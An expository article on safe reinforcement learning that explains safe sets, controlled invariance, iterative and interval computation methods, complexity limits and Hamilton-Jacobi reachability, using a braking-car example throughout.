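# Safe reinforcement learning with reachability analysis and control barrier functions, and why safe sets are hard to compute in continuous systems

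## What a safe set is and why learning by trial and error needs one

Safe reinforcement learning studies how machines can learn by trial and error while avoiding failure states, such as collisions and falls. It combines machine learning methods for improving with experience and control theory methods for proving that a moving system stays within bounds. The central concept is the safe set, which contains the states from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever. If an engineer can compute that set, the learner can take any action while well inside it, and a controller has to override the learner only at the edge. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the set by solving a partial differential equation, and control barrier functions turn a set into a limit on each action. Constrained policy optimization limits an expected cost instead of using a safe set.

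In reinforcement learning, at each step an agent observes the state (the numbers that describe the system now, such as position and speed), takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which the agent picks an action in each state. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later keeps about 37% of its weight. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to explore by trying actions whose value it does not yet know. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a simple way to do this called the ε-greedy rule, in which the agent takes the action that looks best most of the time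 and a random one with small probability ε.

### Why exploration is dangerous on a physical system

A bad random action in a video game loses some points, but on a machine with mass and momentum it can wreck the machine or injure somebody, and a wrecked robot collects no more data. Bista notes that a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world. Smaller accidents are fairly common. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports a turn that swung the rear of a robot into a cabinet, a lift that overloaded a wrist, and an arm posture that drove an elbow into a camera. Damage can also build up slowly. The robot in *The Open Ant* (2026) was designed to tolerate random exploration, but it wore holes in its feet as it learned.

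A large penalty for crashing does not prevent the first crash, because the agent receives the penalty only when it crashes. The agent must be safe while it learns as well as afterwards, and *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) calls for guarantees of both.

Engineers have often managed the risks of learning by trial and error by controlling the test conditions. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) list a pilot ready to take over a learning helicopter, an empty test track for a sliding car and a safety net around an aerobatic drone. They object that such measures do not carry over to other settings and that handing control to a pilot is a known source of accidents. Training in simulation avoids many crashes on real hardware, but small differences between the simulator and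 the real machine can disrupt a neural network policy. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which presents a method for reducing falls during training, leaves the transfer from simulation to a physical robot to future work.

AI safety researchers call this problem safe exploration. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed it as one of five research problems about accidents. Their example was a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They pointed out that the ε-greedy rule makes no attempt to avoid danger, and that a more sophisticated scheme could do more harm than random moves by following one coherent bad plan for a long time. The usual remedy was to hard-code an escape, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. That works when few things can go wrong and the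 designers know all of them. Amodei and colleagues thought it unlikely to be feasible for an agent running a power grid.

Two of their suggestions essentially describe safe sets. One was to let the agent act freely in a region where even its worst action leaves time for a rescue. The other was to allow any action from which a trusted policy can recover, so an aircraft may dive towards the ground if it can still pull out. Ten years later, Vignola, Lee and colleagues still call safe exploration a fundamental challenge in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

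A computed safe set does not address accidents that happen because people do not engage with a system's safety features. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) looks at two accidents with automated cars and traces both mainly to this cause, rather than to how the features worked.

### The constraint set and the safe set

Whether a system can still avoid danger depends on more than its current distance from it. Suppose a car is x metres from a wall, approaching at v metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by at most a = 5 m/s². The car must not hit the wall, so the constraint set contains all states with x ≥ 0. Stopping from speed v takes at least v²/(2a) metres, so the car can avoid the wall only if x ≥ v²/(2a). The states that satisfy this second condition form the safe set.

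At 20 m/s the car needs 40 m to stop. If it is 30 m from the wall, it has not yet broken any rule, but it is already certain to crash, because even with full braking it reaches the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. At 15 m/s the car needs only 22.5 m to stop, so 30 m would be ample. A distance sensor alone therefore cannot show whether the car is safe. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works through the same example for a robot and uses the standard term for states from which a crash is certain, inevitable collision states.

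(The words vary between papers. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use "safe set" for what is here the constraint set, and call the smaller one control-invariant.)

Controlled invariance is the property that makes a set safe. It means that from every state in the set, some available action keeps the system in the set. The constraint set lacks this property, because no action can keep a car in the set if it is touching the wall at 20 m/s. The safe set has it even at its edge, where the distance to the wall, x, equals the stopping distance, v²/(2a). Under full braking, x shrinks at v metres per second, and the stopping distance shrinks at the same rate because its derivative is v·(−a)/a = −v. The car therefore stays on the edge of the set and stops just at the wall.

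Many sets are controlled invariant, including the set of states in which the car stands still, but a car kept in that set can't go anywhere. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers often know such trivial sets, but that a robot that must always be able to stop within a short planning horizon moves slowly. The aim is to find the maximal safe set, the largest controlled invariant set inside the constraint set.

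A larger safe set gives a learner more room to experiment. The state of a physical system moves continuously, so it can leave the set only by crossing the edge. Fisac and colleagues point out that it is therefore enough to impose the safe action at the edge, and the learner may try anything in the interior. At 20 m/s and 100 m from the wall, the car can accelerate, coast or brake as its policy chooses.

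So far the car has followed its formula exactly. A disturbance is any influence that the agent does not choose, such as a slope, a gust or an error in the model of the brakes. Fisac and colleagues treat everything they cannot model as a disturbance and assume only that it stays within a stated bound. A set is robustly controlled invariant if some policy keeps the state inside it under every disturbance within that bound. Suppose a slope can accelerate the car towards the wall by up to 1 m/s². In the worst case the car then slows at only 4 m/s², and from 20 m/s it needs 50 m to stop instead of 40 m.

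The bound is hard to choose. A bound of 2 m/s² raises the required distance to 67 m, which leaves the learner less room to explore. But if the engineer assumes 1 m/s² and the true value is 2 m/s², a car that starts braking 50 m from the wall, as the calculation allows, hits it at 10 m/s.

### Erring on the inside

Engineers seldom have the exact safe set, so they use approximations. An inner approximation lies inside the true set. An outer approximation contains the true set and, unless it is exact, also some states from which failure is unavoidable. For speeds up to 20 m/s, replacing the curved boundary of the car's safe set with the straight line x = 2v gives an inner approximation, x ≥ 2v. At 10 m/s this requires 20 m when 10 m would be enough, so the car brakes earlier than it has to. An engineer who overestimates the brakes at 6.25 m/s² gets an outer approximation, x ≥ v²/12.5, which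 allows a distance of 32 m at 20 m/s. A car that starts braking at that distance hits the wall at almost 9 m/s. Only an inner approximation can support a safety guarantee, because its error wastes time but doesn't cause a crash.

Lunardi and colleagues warn that an inner approximation of the maximal safe set need not itself be controlled invariant, and the straight line shows how this happens. At 15 m/s and 30 m from the wall, the car is on the line. One second of full braking brings it to 10 m/s and 17.5 m, which is outside the approximate set because the line requires 20 m at that speed. The car is still safe: after another second of braking it is back on the line, and it stops 7.5 m short of the wall. But a controller instructed only to stay in the set has no permitted action at 15 m/s and 30 m, because even full braking, the safest action available, takes the car outside. Either the stored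 set must itself be controlled invariant, or the controller needs a fallback policy, here full braking, that is known to work from every state in the set. Lunardi and colleagues instead define wider classes of sets, which the state may leave for a limited number of steps before it returns.

### Three promises

"Safe" can mean at least three things in this literature, and the differences matter more than the shared word suggests.

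The strongest safety guarantee is that the system never leaves the constraint set under any allowed disturbance. A robustly controlled invariant set provides this guarantee, but only if the model and the disturbance bound are correct.

A weaker guarantee allows failure with probability at most δ. Brunke and colleagues apply this limit to each time step, whereas Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to the whole run, requiring the state to stay in the set from start to finish with probability at least 1 − δ. If each step were safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a run of 1,000 steps would stay safe only 37% of the time.

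The third promise is that the expected total cost of a run will not exceed a limit d, where the designer assigns a cost to undesirable states. This is the basis of the constrained Markov decision process, the formal setting for constrained policy optimization. A limit on the average restricts any single run only loosely. Suppose each time step in violation costs 1 and d = 0.1. A policy that spends one step in violation in one run out of ten meets the limit exactly, and so does a policy that spends ten steps in violation in one run out of a hundred, although the first policy fails in ten times as many runs.

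Mestres and colleagues show that a suitable cost can make the average-cost condition imply the probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent. With the cost just described, the chance of any violation cannot exceed the expected cost, so setting d = 0.01 keeps the chance of failure at or below 1%. That limit also rules out a policy that fails in only 0.5% of runs but spends 100 steps in violation each time it fails. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter variant in which the total cost must stay under its limit with probability 1, so low-cost runs cannot offset high-cost ones.

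Each guarantee can apply only to the final policy or to every policy the agent tries while learning. Vignola and colleagues observe that many algorithms that limit expected cost ensure the limit is met only once learning has converged. Their own method meets the limit in every episode with high probability, though the limit is still on an average. They also state that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some prior knowledge of the dynamics. For example, an agent driving at 20 m/s, 40 m from an obstacle, cannot safely test whether its brakes deliver 5 m/s² or 0.5 m/s².

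### What changes when the states are continuous

If a system had only a short list of possible states, a computer could find the safe set by elimination. It would remove the failure states, then repeatedly remove every state from which no action is sure to avoid the states already removed, until nothing changed. The car's state is a pair of real numbers, so its possible states can't be listed, and the safe set has to be stored in another form. That form could be a shape with straight or curved sides, a grid with a value at each point, or a function whose sign separates inside from outside, such as h(x, v) = x − v²/(2a), which is positive in the interior and zero on the edge.

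The car is unusual in having an exact formula for its safe set. Lunardi and colleagues describe exact computation as generally intractable for nonlinear systems, which include most robots. The difficulty grows with the number of state variables. Yun and colleagues test their method on systems with up to ten and say earlier provably safe learning methods struggle or become impractical at that size.

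An approximate function can be badly wrong 200 m from the wall without consequence if its sign is right, but near the edge of the safe set a small error can change the sign. Suppose a grid stores the car's stopping distance at whole metres per second and the controller rounds the speed down. At 20.9 m/s it uses a stopping distance of 40 m, when the true distance is 43.7 m. At 5.9 m/s the same rounding underestimates the distance by only 1 m, so the error is largest where a crash would be worst. Rounding up keeps the approximation inside the true safe set but causes some unnecessary braking. The controller must also allow for the time between decisions. If it acts every tenth of a second, a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m between decisions, so the controller must intervene at 42 m from the wall, or earlier if the car might be accelerating.

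Training tends to lead the policy to these errors. If the reward favours a quick arrival, braking late increases it, so the car spends more time close to the edge of the set as the policy improves.

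## Computing safe sets for linear systems

Safe sets are hard to compute even when the dynamics are known exactly and are linear, one of the simplest forms they can take. In a linear system, each state variable at the next time step is a weighted sum of the current state variables and the inputs (the control engineer's word for actions), plus a disturbance. If x is the current state and x⁺ is the next state, then x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w. The matrices A and B hold the weights, the agent chooses the input u from a set U, and the disturbance w can take any value in a set W.

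The car from the previous section has linear dynamics. Suppose it makes one decision per second and u is its acceleration towards the wall, between −5 and 5 m/s². Its distance then changes from x to x − v − u/2 and its speed from v to v + u. Its safe set has a curved edge, x = v²/10, even though the dynamics are linear. The standard algorithm builds up this edge from straight lines, adding one at a time.

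### Working backwards from the constraints

The algorithm relies on a single operation. For any set of states R, pre(R) contains the states from which some allowed input sends the system into R under every disturbance:

pre(R) = {x : some u in U puts Ax + Bu + w in R for every w in W}

The agent must choose the input u before it learns the disturbance w. A set R inside the constraint set X is robustly controlled invariant exactly when R ⊆ pre(R), so applying pre once is enough to check a proposed safe set.

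Finding the maximal safe set takes repeated applications. In 1972 Dimitri Bertsekas introduced the iteration

R₀ = X, Rᵢ₊₁ = pre(Rᵢ) ∩ X.

R₁ contains the states from which the agent can guarantee meeting the constraints for one more step, R₂ those from which it can guarantee this for two, and so on. No round removes a safe state, so every Rᵢ is an outer approximation of the maximal safe set. If a round removes nothing, the current set satisfies R ⊆ pre(R) and is the maximal safe set.

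For the car, let X be the set of states with x ≥ 0 and a speed of at most 20 m/s. Full braking is always the safest input. The first round adds the condition x ≥ v − 2.5, because a car that violates it will be past the wall one second later. The next three rounds add x ≥ 2v − 10, x ≥ 3v − 22.5 and x ≥ 4v − 40. The fifth condition, x ≥ 5v − 62.5, removes no more states at speeds up to 20 m/s, so the algorithm stops. In the final set, a car at 20 m/s must be at least 40 m from the wall, which is the stopping distance from the previous section.

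Each of these lines touches the curve x = v²/10 at one point and lies below it elsewhere. A safe set computed in discrete time guarantees safety only at the moments when the agent makes a decision, so the car can still hit the wall between decisions. At 17.5 m/s, for example, the lines allow the car to be 30 m from the wall, but it needs 30.6 m to stop. Under full braking, it is exactly at the wall after three seconds and again after four, but it goes 0.6 m past the wall in between.

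If a system has finitely many states, the iteration always finishes, because every round that changes anything removes at least one state. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) uses this argument to prove that its version of the iteration stops at the maximal set. With continuous states, each round can remove a thinner slice than the last, so the iteration may never finish.

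### A limit that the iteration never reaches

A two-state example by Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, shows this happening. The matrix A has rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), and B is the column (0, 1), so the dynamics are

x₁⁺ = x₂ + α
x₂⁺ = x₁ + x₂ + u + α.

The same disturbance α, between −1 and 1, affects both variables, and the input u lies between −100 and 100. The constraints are x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100, x₂ ≤ 3x₁ − 50 and x₂ ≥ 26.

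Only the lower bound on x₂ changes from round to round. Call its current value b, and write s for x₁ + x₂ + u, which the agent can set through u. The next state is then (x₂ + α, s + α), and it must meet two conditions:

- The second variable must stay above the bound, so s + α ≥ b. The worst case is α = −1, which gives s ≥ b + 1.
- The next state must also satisfy x₂⁺ ≤ 3x₁⁺ − 50, so s + α ≤ 3(x₂ + α) − 50. The worst case is again α = −1, which gives s ≤ 3x₂ − 52.

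A suitable s exists only if b + 1 ≤ 3x₂ − 52, or x₂ ≥ (b + 53)/3. The limit on u and the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100 do not affect this bound. Each round therefore replaces b with (b + 53)/3. Starting from 26, the bound rises to 26.33, 26.44, 26.48 and 26.49, approaching 26.5, the value that the formula leaves unchanged. Each round cuts the remaining gap to a third but never to zero, so the iteration never finishes.

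Stopping at 26.48 and ignoring the remaining 0.02 would leave unsafe states in the computed set, because the dynamics run in the opposite direction to the computation and triple the gap at each step. From x₂ = 26.49, the largest s that respects the slanted constraint is 27.47, and with α = −1 the next value of x₂ is 26.47. The next three values are 26.41, 26.23 and 25.69, and the last breaks the constraint on x₂. If the agent picks a larger s to keep x₂ up, it breaks the slanted constraint instead. A state only 0.01 outside the safe set can therefore fail in four steps.

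The bound of R₃ is about 26.48. When the state is at that bound, a controller that has to keep it in R₃ has no permitted input, because the best value it can reach under the worst disturbance is 26.44. Rungger and Tabuada point out that the sets Rᵢ are in general not controlled invariant, so an engineer cannot derive a safe controller from any of them, however close they come to the true set.

In some cases the iteration finishes. One is a controllable system without disturbances in which X and U are finite unions of boxes, once the engineer has written the system in a suitable standard form. (A system is controllable if, without disturbances, inputs of unlimited size could move the state from anywhere to anywhere within n steps, where n is the number of state variables.) Another is a stable system with no inputs, where the safe set contains the starting states that never lead to a broken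 constraint. *On Complexity Bounds for the Maximal Admissible Set of Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Ossareh and Kolmanovsky, 2023) explains that finitely many linear inequalities describe this set under standard conditions, but that their number isn't known in advance. The paper gives two ways to compute an upper bound on it. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) extends this kind of result to systems in which the matrix A is also uncertain and may change at every step. It proves that the iteration stops under a stability condition and some conditions on the sets, and it bounds the number of rounds.

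Engineers also had ways to avoid the problem before 2016. One is to start from the origin and add the states that can reach it in one step, then two steps, and so on. This works when there are no disturbances and the constraint sets contain the origin in their interior. Every set in the sequence is controlled invariant, so the computation can stop at any step and still give a safe set. A second approach shrinks the target set by a constant factor in each round, which requires X to contain a suitable convex set around the origin. Neither works for the two-state example, which has a disturbance and constraints that exclude the origin.

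### Two ways to stop early

Rungger and Tabuada offer two remedies, one that relaxes the constraints slightly and one that leaves out part of the safe set. Both assume that X and U are compact (closed and bounded). The first also requires the system to be controllable, as does the proof that the second need not leave out much of the safe set.

The outer method runs the ordinary iteration until Rᵢ ⊆ Rᵢ₊ₙ + ε𝔹, where 𝔹 is the cube of points whose coordinates all lie between −1 and 1. The test succeeds once every point in Rᵢ is within ε, in each coordinate, of a point that remains after n more rounds. Because the sets converge, this happens after finitely many rounds for every ε > 0.

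Next the engineer computes a constant c that measures the effort needed to correct a small error. In the undisturbed system, the agent must be able to steer any deviation of size ε to zero within n steps, while keeping the deviation and the correcting inputs within δ = cε. A linear program finds c, though in the two-state example it can be found by hand. To remove a deviation (d₁, d₂), the agent adds −(d₁ + d₂) to its first input and −d₂ to its second. The first correction can be as large as 2ε, so c = 2.

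The method then returns all states that are the sum of a point in Rᵢ₊ⱼ and a deviation that the agent can remove in j steps, for some j from 1 to n. This set is invariant. Suppose the state is a point in Rᵢ₊ₙ plus a deviation that the agent can remove in n steps. Because the system is linear, the agent can choose one input for the point and another for the deviation, and apply their sum. Each step moves the point to the previous set in the sequence and leaves a deviation that the agent can remove in one fewer step. After n steps the deviation is gone and the state lies in Rᵢ. By the stopping test, every state in Rᵢ is within ε of Rᵢ₊ₙ, so the state is again a point in Rᵢ₊ₙ plus a small deviation, and the cycle can repeat.

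The drawback is that states and inputs may exceed their limits by up to δ. In the two-state example, two more rounds raise the lower bound by 4/3ⁱ⁺², so at i = 3 the method can stop with ε = 4/243 and δ = 8/243, or about 0.033. The set it returns reaches down to x₂ ≈ 26.465, so the original requirement x₂ ≥ 26 still holds everywhere in the set, but the state may violate the other two constraints. An engineer who cannot accept any violation can shrink X and U by δ before starting, so that the relaxed limits fall within the real ones.

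Rungger and Tabuada call this method δ-complete. If X, U and W are finite unions of polytopes (bounded sets with flat sides), a computer can carry out every step, and the method always terminates. It either produces an empty set, which proves that no safe set exists, or returns a set that is robustly controlled invariant under constraints relaxed by δ. The second outcome does not show whether a safe set exists under the original constraints.

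The inner method keeps the original constraints and adds an artificial disturbance of up to ρ in every coordinate. It runs the same iteration against the combined disturbance, stops when Rᵢ ⊆ Rᵢ₊₁ + ρ𝔹, and returns Rᵢ₊₁. From any state in Rᵢ₊₁, some input keeps the next state inside Rᵢ under both disturbances. Because Rᵢ extends at most ρ beyond Rᵢ₊₁, the same input keeps the next state inside Rᵢ₊₁ when only the real disturbance acts.

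In the two-state example, the rule for the bound becomes b → (b + 53 + 5ρ)/3. With ρ = 1 the method stops after two rounds at a bound of 28.67, and with ρ = 0.1 it stops after three at 26.72. Both sets are invariant, and the smaller ρ leaves out less of the true set, which begins at 26.5. Rungger and Tabuada prove that for a small enough ρ the result contains every invariant set that keeps a chosen margin from the limits on states and inputs. The method may return an empty set if staying safe requires reaching those limits, so an empty result here does not prove that the task is impossible.

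The inner result is stated for all compact sets, but the last step of the proof needs Rᵢ₊₁ to be convex, with no holes or dents. A counterexample is x⁺ = 2x + u, where x must stay between −10 and 10 and u must be either −10.5 or 10.5. With ρ = 1, the first round keeps the states whose distance from zero is between 0.75 and 9.75. The method then stops, because enlarging this set by 1 fills the hole in the middle. But the set includes x = 5.25, from which the next state is either 21, which breaks the constraint, or 0, from which both inputs break it one step later. When obstacles make the sets non-convex, an engineer should check the result directly with R ⊆ pre(R), or use the outer method with shrunken constraints, since its proof does not need convexity.

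### How the description of the set grows

A computer stores a polytope as a list of linear inequalities. To find pre(R), it lists the inequalities that x and u must jointly satisfy, then eliminates u by pairing every lower bound on u with every upper bound. The two-state example needed only one pair, but ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds give up to 100 new inequalities, and the next round starts from this longer list. Many of the new inequalities are redundant and the computer can delete them, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

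Rungger and Tabuada tested the outer method on a model of a small rotorcraft with four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. The craft had to stay inside a 40-by-20 rectangle, with each velocity component at most 0.5 and each acceleration component at most 0.17, and it made a decision every 2.6 seconds. They placed 0, 5 or 10 rectangular obstacles at random and set the disturbance to 0, 10 or 20% of the maximum acceleration. With ε = 0.01, they ran the computation to termination on a single core of a desktop processor. With five obstacles and the 10% disturbance, the test succeeded once R₃ was within 0.01 of R₁. The number of half-spaces did not grow exponentially, although it can in the worst case.

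This result is encouraging, but the problem is probably fairly easy for its size. The two directions of motion are independent except where obstacles connect them, and the iteration needed few rounds. The tolerance also matters more than it seems. Here c = 1, so δ is also 0.01, which is negligible for position but about 6% of the maximum acceleration.

How a program organizes the calculation also affects its running time. Wang and Axehill compare three versions of the iteration for systems without inputs, which produce the same sequence of sets but pass the inequalities from round to round differently. Their running times differ substantially, and the best choice depends on how many matrices the uncertain dynamics involve, how many rounds the iteration needs and how the program removes redundant inequalities.

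### Proved limits on exact computation

In 2016, Rungger and Tabuada wrote that computing the maximal safe set exactly was an open problem for most types of constraint set. The proved hardness results concern narrower questions, and some hold even for systems without inputs or disturbances.

*On the Complexity of the Escape Problem for Linear Dynamical Systems* (D'Costa, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2021) concerns the system x⁺ = Ax and a compact set K described by polynomial inequalities. The problem is to decide whether every trajectory that starts in K eventually leaves it, or equivalently, whether the safe set inside K is empty. An algorithm can always decide this, but the problem is as hard as deciding a class of statements of the form "there are real numbers X such that, for all real numbers Y, these polynomial inequalities hold". That class includes deciding whether a system of polynomial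 equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

The number of rounds can also be enormous. *Bounding the Escape Time of a Linear Dynamical System* (D'Costa, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2022) proves that if every trajectory leaves K, the slowest may need a number of steps that is doubly exponential in the number of state variables. In the paper's example, a point moves around a circle by about 53 degrees per step and never returns to exactly the same place. The set K is the whole circle except for a tiny gap. Every trajectory eventually lands in the gap, so the safe set is empty, but getting there can take many steps when the gap is narrow.

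Adding state variables that never change makes the gap extremely narrow while keeping the problem's description very short. The first equals 1/2, each of the others must equal the square of the one before, and the last sets the width of the gap. With ten of these variables, the system can satisfy the constraints for at least 2²⁵⁶ steps from some starting points. Bertsekas's iteration would reach the empty set after finitely many rounds, but too many for any computer to run. The tolerance δ avoids such cases, because relaxing the constraints by any practical amount closes the gap.

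A problem related to computing safe sets is deciding whether suitable inputs can take a linear system from one given state to exactly another. *On the Decidability of Reachability in Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Fijalkow, Ouaknine and colleagues, 2018) proves that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case, when the set of allowed inputs is a finite union of affine subspaces (points, lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents). When the allowed inputs form a polytope, the problem is at least as hard as the Positivity Problem, the problem of deciding whether all terms of a sequence such as the Fibonacci numbers are nonnegative. Whether the Positivity Problem is decidable had been an open question since the 1970s when the paper was written. These theorems do not show that safe sets of linear systems are uncomputable, because reaching an exact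 state is a different task from staying in a set forever.

### What is lost with nonlinear dynamics

The methods above use linearity in at least three ways. Working backwards from a flat-sided set gives another flat-sided set, which a computer can store exactly. If the constraint and input sets are convex, so is the safe set. The outer method adds an input for the point to an input for the deviation, which works only because the effects of inputs add up.

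Nonlinear systems lack these advantages. Li and Liu (2016), in *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems*, list two obstacles to running the iteration on a nonlinear system. The iteration may still never finish, and a computer generally can no longer calculate even one application of pre exactly. For polynomial dynamics, *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* (2017) treats it as an open question whether finitely many polynomial inequalities always describe the maximal set.

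Interval methods replace the exact calculation with one that errs in a known direction. They divide the constraint set into boxes and, for each box, compute an interval that contains every possible next state. This interval is often too large. For the function x − x² on the box from 0 to 1, simple interval arithmetic subtracts the range of x² from the range of x and gives −1 to 1, although the true range is 0 to 0.25. Splitting the box in half narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.75, and further splitting narrows it more.

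Li and Liu apply this to switched systems, where the agent picks one of finitely many modes at each step. The algorithm keeps a box if some mode sends all of it into the current set, and removes it if every mode sends all of it outside. It splits any other box in half until its width falls below a chosen precision ε. There are only finitely many boxes of that size, so the process must end. Keeping the undecided boxes gives an outer approximation, which converges to the maximal safe set as ε shrinks. Discarding them gives an inner approximation, but for this Li and Liu require the system to have some margin of robustness. In the two-state example, even the best action from a state with x₂ = 26.5 returns x₂ to 26.5 in the worst case, so a calculation with any rounding error cannot confirm that the state stays safe.

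*Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (Brown, Khajenejad et al., 2023) extended the approach to inputs that vary continuously. Control-affine systems, which include many robots, can be nonlinear in the state but are linear in the input. For a small box of states, changing the input then mainly slides the region of possible next states without changing its shape. The algorithm only has to check whether an input can slide this region into the current set, and it finds a whole range of safe inputs at once. It always terminates, and the set it returns is controlled invariant. This set also contains every invariant set in which the agent can keep the next state at least a distance r from the edge, where r is proportional to ε. Most of the computing time is spent subtracting polytopes from one another, for which the best known algorithms take exponential time.

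Brown and colleagues tested their method on an inverted pendulum on a cart, with two state variables and one input, in a small region around the upright position. In 0.54 seconds, it found a safe set that covered 97.9% of the region. Li and Liu's method needs a finite list of inputs, and with 10 sample values it covered only 59.8%. With 1,000 values it also covered 97.9% and took 0.59 seconds, so the new method has little advantage over fine sampling on this problem. The advantage should be larger with several inputs, since 1,000 values for each of two inputs make a million combinations.

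Both methods need more computation as state variables are added. At a precision of 0.001, a region one unit wide in each direction can need a million boxes for two variables and 10¹² for four. Boxes still make it possible to control whether the computed set is too small or too large. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that a safe set computed on a finite grid of points, by contrast, may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation, and may include unsafe states.

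## Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and the cost of more dimensions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes safe sets for nonlinear systems without building them from polytopes or boxes. For each state, it computes the smallest margin to failure along the future path, assuming the agent acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as harmful as possible. The safe set contains the states where this margin is not negative. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists among the method's advantages its ability to accept general nonlinear dynamics, handle bounded disturbances and represent sets of any shape. The method's main drawback is that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

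### Safety as a game

In continuous time, the dynamics give the state's rate of change, ṡ = f(s, u, d), instead of a next state. Here s is the whole state, u is the action and d is the disturbance, and both u and d must stay within fixed bounds. The engineer chooses a margin function l(s) that is nonnegative exactly in the constraint set. A common choice is the signed distance to the failure region, which is negative inside it. For the car, l(s) = x, the distance to the wall.

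The score of a run is the lowest value that l takes along it, so the score is negative exactly when the run breaks the constraint at some moment. Fisac and colleagues treat safety as a game in which the agent tries to raise this score and the disturbance acts to lower it. The safety value function V(s) is the score from state s when both play optimally. A score has slopes, unlike a yes-or-no label for failure, so an equation can describe how it changes from one state to the next.

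The disturbance has an advantage in this game because it can respond to the agent's current action, though not to future ones. Real wind does not react to a drone's controls, but as Bansal and colleagues explain, a guarantee has to cover the worst possible disturbance for whatever action the agent takes. The advantage makes no difference if the action and the disturbance affect the dynamics separately, as they do for the car, where their effects add up.

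### The equation

With time divided into steps, the calculation would be short. Start with V₀ = l and repeat

Vₖ₊₁(s) = min{ l(s), max over u of min over d of Vₖ(next state) }.

The smallest margin from now on is either the current margin or the smallest margin from the next state on, whichever is lower. The states with Vₖ ≥ 0 are exactly the sets Rₖ in Bertsekas's iteration. Shrinking the time step to zero gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation in its variational form:

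min{ l(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(s, u, d) } = 0, with V(s, T) = l(s).

V(s, t) is the smallest margin reached from time t to a final time T. The gradient ∇V lists how fast V changes with each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The maximum and minimum select the best action against the worst disturbance, and ∂V/∂t adds the effect of having less time left. The condition V(s, T) = l(s) means that the smallest margin is the current one when no time is left.

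The equation requires both expressions in the braces to be at least zero and one of them to equal zero. l − V cannot be negative, because the smallest margin from now on cannot exceed the margin now. If l = V, the system is at its smallest margin now. If V is smaller than l, the smallest margin lies ahead. V must then stay constant until the system reaches it, provided both sides play optimally, so the other expression is zero.

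Without l − V, the equation would account only for the final moment, so a car that drove into the wall and backed out before then would count as safe. Safety depends on the reachable tube, the states that lead to failure at any point up to the final time, rather than the reachable set, which includes only the states that end in failure at exactly the final time.

As T moves further into the future, V stops depending on time inside the safe set and becomes the safety value function V(s). (Some papers reverse the signs. In Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a positive value means failure.)

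### The braking car

The car's state is (x, v). Its distance changes at the rate −v and its speed at the rate u, where u lies between −a and a, and a = 5 m/s². For v ≥ 0 the safety value function is

V = x − v²/(2a),

the distance that would remain once the car had stopped. It is negative if the car cannot stop in time: at 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, V is −10 m.

This function satisfies the equation. V rises by 1 for each metre of distance and falls by v/a for each extra metre per second of speed, so it changes at the rate −v − uv/a along the car's path. Under full braking, u = −a, this rate is zero. If the car coasts, V falls at v metres per second, and under full acceleration it falls twice as fast.

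The time-dependent solution connects this curve to the straight lines in the previous section. If the car cannot stop within the remaining τ seconds, then V = x − vτ + 2.5τ². Setting V to zero for τ = 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives those four lines. Continuous time adds all the lines in between, which together form the curve, so the car can no longer slip past the wall between decisions. The car takes four seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so once at least four seconds remain, moving T later does not change V for speeds up to 20 m/s.

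Now suppose that the car may lose up to 1 m/s² of its braking. The speed changes at the rate u + d, with d between 0 and 1, and the solution becomes

V = x − v²/8.

At 20 m/s this gives the same 50 m as before. If the car brakes fully under the worst disturbance, V stays constant. If the car loses no braking, V rises at v/4, which is 5 m/s at 20 m/s, so the car gains margin.

### Kinks and viscosity solutions

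The car's value function is smooth, but most value functions are not. For example, a vehicle driving straight at a tree can pass it on the left or the right. V is the larger of the two margins, and its graph has a kink on the centre line, where the better side changes. V has no gradient there, so the equation has no meaning in the ordinary sense. Fisac and colleagues assume conditions under which V has a gradient almost everywhere, but ignoring the kinks would still allow false solutions.

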